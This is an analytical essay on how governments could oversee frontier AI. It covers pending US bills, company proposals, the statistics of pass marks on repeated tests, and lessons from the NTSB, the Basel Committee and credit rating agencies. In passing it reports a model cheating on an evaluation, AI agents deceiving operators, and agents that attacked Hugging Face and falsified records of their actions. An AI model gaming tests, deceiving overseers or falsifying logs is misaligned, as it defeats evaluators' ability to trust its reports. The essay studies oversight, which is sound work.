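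- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the annual auditor need not hold a licence. Stelling and colleagues found that companies word many of their commitments too vaguely to breach, so a developer can follow its policy even if the policy is inadequate. A compliance auditor might have to pass that developer, but a licensed verifier could say that the policy was too weak.

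Several clauses of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would address problems that METR encountered at OpenAI. A verifier would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The verifier would also have to describe any important limits on its access. The developer could redact the public version, but the government could read the full report and review any redaction that seemed too broad.

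A developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it would do about each recommendation, and the verifier would have another week to say whether that was enough. The bill's penalties of up to $1 million a day cover failures to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report. They do not expressly cover a developer that responds on time but rejects the recommendations. Under the bill, later regulations would specify when corrective action is mandatory.

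The secretary of commerce would have the power to stop a model. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. Unlike the NSA review, these orders could apply to a model that a company used only internally.

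The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. That definition is fairly precise, but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk simply as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a foreseeable risk is arguably already present, a court would have to work out what "imminent" adds.

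Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but would not have to follow the advice. A technical assessment would be compulsory only if the secretary had already published relevant testing methods. Otherwise the secretary could stop a model without testing it, as long as the written finding gave facts and reasons. The Act would give evaluators a direct way to warn the official who can act, but it would not guarantee that a test decides the matter.

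### Other proposals and their prospects

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, released a six-point framework in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, the government and third parties would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide suggested that government specialists might test whether models help with weapons, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework contains no bill text and does not settle on penalties.

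OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June. Khan (2026) examines it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint would require the American testing center to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. As in Gottheimer's bill, the developer could release the model if the center missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic published a stricter proposal, modelled on aviation regulation, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its evaluation.

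| Proposal or law | Who evaluates | When | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office or appointed experts | Mostly after release | Commission |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release and after major changes | NSA, through its recommendations, if it meets the deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Every year, or at least every six months for verifiers | Secretary of commerce, in an emergency |
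| OpenAI's blueprint | American testing center | Before release | No one |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and third parties | Continuously | Undecided |

The American bills had little time left after the November 2026 elections, because bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. S. 5616, a bill in the previous Congress that would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, lapsed this way. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Gottheimer introduced his bill only eight weeks before the deadline, and a week later he was already talking about what the next Congress might pass.

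The elections could affect which bills get a hearing, because the majority party chooses the committee chairs. Roll Call suggested in October that Cantwell's framework could shape her approach if Democrats won the Senate and she returned as chair of the commerce committee. The Republican chair, Ted Cruz, had spoken of a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and of replacing the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act offers both. It would stop states from adding their own rules on frontier-model transparency, audits and incident reports.

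Donald Trump could also veto any bill. His June order ruled out mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, so compulsory NSA review would be hard to get past him. Regular audits combined with limits on state law look more likely to pass, but Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system works, there could be a period when neither applies. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients.

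### Ten runs and a pass mark

A release gate requires a yes-or-no decision based on a test result, and evidence that is good enough for advice may be too weak to support that decision. The uncertainty can be wide, as in the British institute's April 2026 cyber test, where a model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs.

Suppose that the runs are independent and that each one succeeds with the same probability *p*. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is then

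C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. The exact 95 per cent interval for *p* comes from asking which success rates fit the result. If the true rate were 6.7 per cent, a model would manage three or more successes only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 65.2 per cent, the model would have three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Three successes in ten are therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

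Now imagine a gate that stops any model with five or more successes in ten. A model that really succeeds 60 per cent of the time passes if it happens to have four or fewer. Adding the chances of zero, one, two, three and four successes gives

0.0001 + 0.0016 + 0.0106 + 0.0425 + 0.1115 = 0.166

so the gate clears this model about 17 per cent of the time. It also makes the opposite mistake. For a model with a true rate of 30 per cent, the chances of five to ten successes add up to 0.150, so the gate stops it about 15 per cent of the time.

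The hypothetical release rule would have allowed the institute's model in April but blocked the later version that succeeded in 6 of 10 runs in May. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size between two identical models.

More runs help a great deal if the pass mark stays at half:

| Runs | 95 per cent interval if 30 per cent succeed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 60 per cent | Chance of stopping a model with a true rate of 30 per cent |
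|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 to 65 per cent | 17 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 20 | 12 to 54 per cent | 13 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 50 | 18 to 45 per cent | 6 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 100 | 21 to 40 per cent | 2 per cent | Less than 0.01 per cent |

An evaluator could often do a hundred runs. If an attack takes a model five hours, a hundred attempts would take about three weeks one after another, and far less in parallel. But more runs do not help when a model's true success rate is close to the pass mark. If the rate is exactly 50 per cent, the gate stops the model 62 per cent of the time with ten runs and 54 per cent with a hundred.

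Repetition also cannot correct a flaw in the test itself. If the evaluator has not found the best way to prompt the model, a hundred runs will only measure more precisely how the model performs with a worse prompt. Extra runs also would not have helped METR decide how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

Someone also has to justify the pass mark. One successful attack may be too many if the target is a power grid, so a regulator might prefer to stop a model after a single success. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would still pass this stricter test about 60 per cent of the time with ten runs, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.95^10. With a hundred runs, it would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. The amount of testing a regulator needs therefore depends on how much harm it will tolerate.

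### How a gate changes the evaluator

A company has good reason to challenge a result that could cost it months of sales. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the secretary of commerce would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to federal court. Its lawyers would ask why the pass mark was set where it was and whether the testers had used the right prompt.

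Appeals can improve testing. A developer with the right to examine a bad result might find a mistake like the one in Singapore's first mathematics score before it caused an unjustified ban. But the developer has no reason to look for mistakes in its favour, so appeals alone would tend to correct only the results that are too harsh.

An evaluator that could be challenged in court is also more careful about what it puts in writing. An official who expects to defend every sentence may leave out a worrying but uncertain finding, or choose a test that is easy to defend over a more relevant one. The British institute's directors, by contrast, could give the prime minister a warning while admitting they were unsure of it.

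Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke a private verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, sees revocation as a way to hold verifiers to account without writing one testing method into law. The threat of revocation should discourage lax auditing, but a verifier could also protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, which would make it harder for the developer and the government to see which ones were urgent.

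The bill would make a verifier immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, unless someone can prove that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would audit a frontier developer if one mistake could bankrupt them. But with much less risk of lawsuits, the quality of the work would depend heavily on the officials who grant and revoke licences.

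Evaluators would also be more tempted by secrecy if release depended on their results, because developers would have more to gain from training for the next test. Under the FRONTIER Act, redacted reports would be published, but the versions that verifiers give the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If the NSA made the decision, outsiders would probably see even less, and would then have to trust that an order to change a model rested on good evidence.

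Companies would also have a strong incentive to lobby over the pass mark. In the ten-run example, raising it from five successes to six would increase the chance of clearing a model with a true success rate of 60 per cent from 17 to 37 per cent. Such a change looks like a technical detail, and only people who follow the tests closely would notice its effect.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness in the thresholds that determine which companies it covers. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. The bill requires the under secretary to consider improvements in efficiency, but these may let a smaller company build a dangerous model with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower the computing threshold.

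Perhaps the greatest loss from letting evaluations block releases would be that developers volunteer less information. A developer as open as OpenAI was with METR about GPT-5.6 Sol could help the evaluator find the ability that blocks its release. The European Commission can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, and the FRONTIER Act would punish some misleading statements. But these rules work best when the evaluator knows what to ask for, and they are unlikely to make an engineer mention an untested hunch about how to get more out of the model.

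### The case for consequences

Supporters of compulsory review reply to these objections that a developer can ignore a test that carries no consequences. The *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, describes the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 as a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". The British record gives this argument some support, since there is no public evidence that the institute's findings have delayed a release.

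Khan argues this most forcefully about rare disasters. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer that released a model against the center's advice would have to disclose the advice and could face lawsuits if the model caused severe harm. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks, because bad publicity and the fear of damages would influence a company. But neither publicity nor damages can undo a biological attack or a loss of control. She considers the center's lack of power to stop a release the weakest point in the design for those dangers.

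Khan also objects to letting a model through when the evaluator runs out of time. The center would be most likely to miss a deadline when several developers submitted models at once or a model needed unusually careful study, so the rule would remove the safeguard when it was most needed. She suggests a time-limited extension or enough money for the center to keep up. Gottheimer's bill includes an extension but still allows automatic release after 60 days.

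Stronger powers would leave open the question of what the evaluator should measure. OpenAI's blueprint does not define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all use the term. The center would have to work out with developers, partly from data they supplied, how to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Companies could then influence what a strict law requires by helping to define its terms. Khan accepts that the center needs their expertise, but she wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

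Congress could write the definitions itself, but that is slow and difficult. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which after four years still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. The FRONTIER Act improves on the blueprint by putting numbers on catastrophic harm, but its standard for an adequate safety policy is much looser. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, and no existing test can measure that balance. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and the developer would then choose among the licensed verifiers. A developer could therefore choose the method as well as the auditor, unless officials refused to license verifiers with more lenient methods.

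However, penalties don't have to depend on a pass mark. A court can decide whether a company gave an evaluator the model it asked for, or hid a result, without knowing the model's true success rate. EU law already allows fines for refusing access, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for very large developers. Lawmakers could adopt such penalties now, even though the evidence needed to block a release is still often too weak or too disputed.

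## Older bodies: accident investigators, bank supervisors and rating agencies

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence from companies, and a court can punish those that refuse, but the board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes bank standards, which have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Credit rating agencies are private companies whose ratings the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote into its rules in 1975. Others came to rely on all three, with very different results.

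### An investigator that cannot give orders

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents on roads, railways, ships and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not write safety rules. It also hears appeals from pilots and mechanics whose licences the aviation regulator has suspended or revoked.

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 as an independent agency inside the Department of Transportation, and moved it out in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) explains that the department regulates and helps run the transport system, so an honest investigation may find the department at fault. In January 2024, for example, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight because four bolts were missing. The board blamed Boeing, but it also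 named weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the department, as a contributing cause.

The law also protects the board's communication with Congress and the public. Under the U.S. Code, the board must send Congress its budget requests and draft testimony at the same time as it sends them to the White House, and no other official may require approval first. It must give the public copies of its investigation records on request, except for trade secrets and other protected information. It may publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, after giving the owner a chance to comment. The American AI testing center has no statute of its own, so it had no comparable protection when the White House halted its reports.

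The board's access to evidence is just as strong. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1134* allows investigators to enter an accident site, do anything necessary to investigate and inspect any related record. Only the board decides who tests the wreckage, how they test it and who may watch. Since 2024 it has also been able to require manufacturers to hand over recorders, the information needed to read them, and the design data needed for its own simulations. METR had none of these rights when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

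### The duty to reply

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* requires the secretary of transportation to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. The secretary can agree to adopt a recommendation in full or in part, or refuse it. The reply must give a timetable for anything the secretary agrees to adopt and detailed reasons for anything the secretary refuses. The board publishes each recommendation and reply in a free online database. Every year the secretary must report to Congress on the airline recommendations that the department has refused or not yet carried out, and explain any missed deadlines.

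A refusal is therefore legal, but an official has to give reasons that journalists and bereaved families can read after the next accident. DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Procedures for Handling National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2026), an order from July, sets a faster 30-day deadline for urgent recommendations and requires the department's agencies to meet the board at least quarterly. But the order has agencies "identify barriers", whereas the statute has the secretary "refuse". The statute still applies, but an agency could use the order's wording to avoid admitting that it had refused.

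An agency that replies promptly to a recommendation can also still be slow to act on it. GAO (1996), the audit office of Congress, recommended that the FAA include target dates in its first replies to recommendations it agreed with, to speed up the work that followed.

The board's dispute with the FAA over sightseeing flights shows what happens when the two disagree. In 2019 the board recommended a single set of national standards for all commercial air tours in powered aircraft. The FAA answered that it had dealt with the problem, partly through a 2024 rule requiring more operators to have a formal system for managing safety risks. The board replied that such a system was no substitute for common standards. In 2025, because the FAA planned no further action, the board closed the recommendation and recorded the FAA's response as unacceptable. The FAA faced no penalty, but both sides' arguments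 are public.

Advice can work quickly when the danger is obvious. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. On 7 March the National Transportation Safety Board issued two urgent recommendations to keep helicopters and airliners apart there, and by its account the transportation secretary acted immediately. The board did not finish its investigation until early 2026.

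Congress can also turn the board's advice into law. The NTSB compared two bills and showed that one would require aircraft to carry equipment for receiving other aircraft's position signals wherever the board had recommended it, while the other, in the version the board analysed, would not. Legislators could see which bill followed the advice, but the decision remained theirs.

### What the 82 per cent counts

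The NTSB has closed more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967, and it reports that recipients carried out 82 per cent of them. The board itself judges whether a recommendation succeeded, and it counts those where the recipient did what it asked, did more, or found an alternative it accepted. It also closes recommendations that no longer apply, for instance because a company has gone out of business, and records these in a separate category.

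Open recommendations don't count towards the rate, however long a dispute has lasted. The board's figures for 2025 show how much this can hide:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Acceptable share | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 per cent | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 100 per cent | 62 |
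| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100 per cent | 38 |
| All transport department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 84 per cent | 197 |
| Everyone else | 77 | 5 | 94 per cent | Not given |

The road safety regulator had a perfect score for the year even though 62 of its disputes with the board were unresolved. The long-run rate also hides changes, because it is based on thousands of old cases and barely moves in response to one bad year. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts it between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent in every year from 1988 to 2008.

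The table also suggests that the duty to reply is not the main reason recipients follow the board's advice. The transportation secretary has that duty, yet companies, states and other recipients without it had a higher acceptance rate in 2025. Perhaps the board asked them for easier changes, since a company can revise its training manual faster than a regulator can change a rule. Companies may also worry more about another accident, or a lawsuit after it, than about an unfavourable entry in a database.

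Limits on the board's role probably help it too. In the NTSB's *Status Definitions*, the board explained that it did not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations, so it can concentrate on preventing the next accident and leave the regulator to decide whether the cost is too high. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so its account of the cause does not directly decide who pays. An AI evaluator whose finding could block a release would not have this protection from the financial consequences of its work.

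The duty to reply would be easy to copy, and both OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act contain versions of it. But the board's right to evidence probably matters more, because a regulator finds it hard to dismiss a recommendation when investigators have examined the wreckage and can show that four bolts were missing.

An evaluator testing a model before release has no accident to examine, so it has to argue that a score in a simulation predicts future harm. The developer can reply that the test was unrealistic. The comparison with the NTSB works better for AI incidents, where an investigator with similar powers could have demanded OpenAI's transcripts instead of negotiating for them. Even then, the evidence would be less secure than flight recorder data, because developers hold the logs on their own systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified some records of what they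 did.

### The Basel Committee and its members' laws

The Basel Committee has no power to inspect a bank or demand its records. Its 45 members, from 28 jurisdictions, are all central banks or bank supervisors, according to *International organizations* by KNF, Poland's financial supervisor. The committee's *Charter* states that its decisions have no legal force. Members still promise to apply its standards at home by an agreed date.

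A standard starts with a written proposal. The committee must invite public comments, normally for 90 days, and usually publishes them. Its members then decide by consensus, and for major decisions the committee also seeks the endorsement of a separate group of central bank governors and heads of supervision. Each jurisdiction then turns the standard into its own law or regulation. The standards are minimums, so a country can be stricter with its banks.

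Consensus lets every member hold out for changes. This slows the committee down and can weaken the text, but it also makes it harder for a member to complain later that others imposed the standard on it. Under the charter, representatives should be senior enough to commit their institutions, and members should promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". NIST, by contrast, has said that its AI center will use the network of AI institutes to advocate for American interests.

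Members also agree to let the committee review whether their national rules match its standards. Reviewers compare the texts and give one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant, but a low grade carries no fine.

The European Union's treatment of derivatives shows both the value and the limits of these reviews. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. It loses value if the other party looks less likely to pay, and after the 2008 crisis the committee required banks to hold capital against that loss. EU law exempted contracts with many non-financial companies, pension funds and governments. In December 2014 the committee's reviewers graded that part of the EU rules non-compliant and the rules as a whole materially non-compliant, the second-lowest grade. The EU kept the exemptions when it revised its banking law in 2024.

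The review made the weakening of the standard public, and other countries could take it into account when dealing with European banks. It did not persuade the EU to change course. One member's delay can also lead another to delay. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the last part of the committee's post-crisis reforms to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do, because it did not want to put British banks at a disadvantage.

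Even with these exceptions, the committee's standards have shaped banking law in most large economies, and many countries outside the committee have adopted them too. This is mainly because its members have power at home. The official who agrees to a standard in Basel often works for the authority that will write the national rule and inspect the banks, and that authority can punish a bank for ignoring the rule without the committee's help.

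The AI institutes' network has a similar consensus process but few members with such powers. If its members agreed on a threshold for dangerous capabilities, the European AI Office could use it in enforcement, but the British and American institutes would have to persuade someone else to act. Peer reviews would not help much, because most members have no binding national rules to review.

When admitting members, the Basel Committee considers how important a country's banks are to global stability. Its members include Chinese authorities, while the AI network has no Chinese member. A similar criterion for the AI network would strongly support admitting China, but doing so would also make consensus harder to reach.

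### Ratings become part of the rules

Some of the Basel Committee's standards relied on the opinions of private companies. Under its 2004 rules, known as Basel II, a bank using the standard method had to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of its loans, after weighting each loan for risk. A loan to a company with a credit rating of AA had a weight of 20 per cent, while a loan to an unrated company had a weight of 100 per cent. For a loan of $100 million, the required capital was

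- $100 million × 20 per cent × 8 per cent = $1.6 million with the AA rating
- $100 million × 100 per cent × 8 per cent = $8 million without a rating

The rating reduced the capital the bank needed by $6.4 million, whether or not the bank learned anything from it.

American regulators had begun writing credit ratings into their rules much earlier. A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors had long used ratings as one source of information among others. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, barred banks from holding bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, needed a simple way to set how much capital brokers had to hold against different bonds. By its own later account, the SEC let brokers use ratings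 to distinguish safer bonds from riskier ones, but only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations".

The SEC's staff decided that Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch qualified. The commission never defined the term or explained how another agency could qualify. The Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up the commission's approach as "we know it when we see it". The commission recognised only four more agencies between 1975 and 2000, which protected the original three from competition.

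The label then spread well beyond the rule the SEC had invented it for. According to the SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005), federal and state laws, foreign rules and private contracts all used ratings from recognised agencies as benchmarks. Each new use adopted the ratings by reference, and none required the agencies to be more accurate.

The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued that the agencies were now selling a "regulatory license" as well as information. If the law lets a pension fund or bank hold a bond more cheaply because of its rating, the rating is valuable even to a buyer who doubts it. The agencies therefore had less to lose from a decline in quality.

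By 2007 the SEC could hardly do without credit rating agencies. Congress had passed a law the year before to replace the informal system of recognising agencies with registration. According to *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating* (2007), the SEC brought part of the new system into force immediately because a period without recognised agencies would disrupt the rules that depended on ratings. That dependence makes it hard for a regulator to threaten a large agency with the loss of its status.

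### What went wrong before 2008

Companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* reports that critics blame this arrangement for overly favourable ratings before the financial crisis. The main agencies had begun charging issuers before the 1975 rule, but the rule and its successors made a high rating worth more to the issuers paying for it.

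Issuer payment cannot fully explain the rating failures. Companies also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up much better in the crisis. The worst failures were in structured products, which banks created by pooling thousands of mortgages and selling claims on the pool in slices. The lower slices took the first losses, so the top slice could get the highest rating, triple-A, even if many of the mortgages were risky.

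The rating of that top slice depended heavily on whether the mortgages would fail together. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of total loss, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the loans fail independently, the chance of that happening is

Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(100 − *k*), for *k* from 21 to 100,

or about 0.08 per cent. If one event, such as a nationwide fall in house prices, would make all of them fail together, the chance is 10 per cent, more than a hundred times higher. Real mortgages lie somewhere between these extremes, and an agency's assumption about where they lie could decide the rating.

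The customers also differed. A manufacturer might issue bonds occasionally, but a few large banks regularly brought the agencies structured products and could take the next deal to another agency. The banks could also adjust the size of a product's slices until an agency's model produced the rating they wanted. This is similar to a developer practising on a safety test until it passes, although the banks were also paying the agencies for the ratings.

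SEC staff examined several rating agencies and published a report in July 2008. They found that some agencies had struggled with the growing number and complexity of deals, and that people involved in rating could also take part in discussions about fees. The SEC cited the report when it tightened its rules.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reached a harsher verdict in 2011. It reported that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities rated triple-A in 2006, 83 per cent were later downgraded. The commission blamed faulty models, pressure from paying clients, competition for market share, too few staff and weak public oversight. Because these causes acted together, the evidence does not show how much of the damage came from regulators' reliance on ratings. But that reliance helped turn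 the agencies' mistakes into a problem for the whole financial system, because so many institutions had to use the same few opinions.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress tried to end regulators' reliance on credit ratings with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 939A required every federal agency to review its rules, remove references to ratings and substitute its own standard of creditworthiness. In April 2011 the SEC voted unanimously to propose removing ratings from several of its rules. The most significant proposed change, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC moves to remove credit ratings* (2011), was to the rule on brokers' capital, where the SEC's reliance on ratings had started.

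The SEC still needed a way to judge bonds. Under the version of the rule it adopted at the end of 2013, brokers can assess credit risk themselves if they follow written procedures. This ended the agencies' special status in that rule, but it gave more discretion to firms that benefit from a favourable assessment.

Other reforms kept the rating agencies but tried to give investors more information. For example, the SEC (2014) required sellers of asset-backed securities, such as those built from mortgages, to publish the findings of any outside review they had obtained of the underlying assets. Investors could then look for problems without relying entirely on the rating.

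None of this did much to reduce the largest agencies' dominance. In March 2024, the same three that the SEC had recognised in 1975 still earned 91 per cent of the recognised agencies' revenue. Dodd-Frank applied only to federal rules, so it left ratings in place in private contracts and investors' own policies. Issuers also still usually paid for their ratings. If a government gives an evaluator's opinion legal force and later repeals the rule, people may keep relying on that opinion out of habit.

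The danger for AI is greatest where a law would let developers choose among private verifiers whose approval has legal value. Licensing alone would not solve this, because the rating agencies had official recognition too. A regulator would also need to check the verifiers' work and be willing to withdraw a large verifier's licence. For that, there would need to be enough competitors to take over its clients.

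Rating agencies are easier to supervise than AI evaluators in one respect. Over the years, anyone can count how many AA-rated companies defaulted and compare the result with lower grades, so an agency that was too generous would eventually have a worse record. AI evaluators judge the risk of rare disasters, and if no disaster follows a favourable verdict, the evaluator may have been right or the developer may have been lucky.

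Default records were also of little use for spotting the risks of structured products, because the agencies had never rated so many of them through a nationwide fall in house prices. Evaluators of frontier models face a similar problem, because each model is new and its developer may replace it within months, before anyone can build a record of how well the evaluator judged it.
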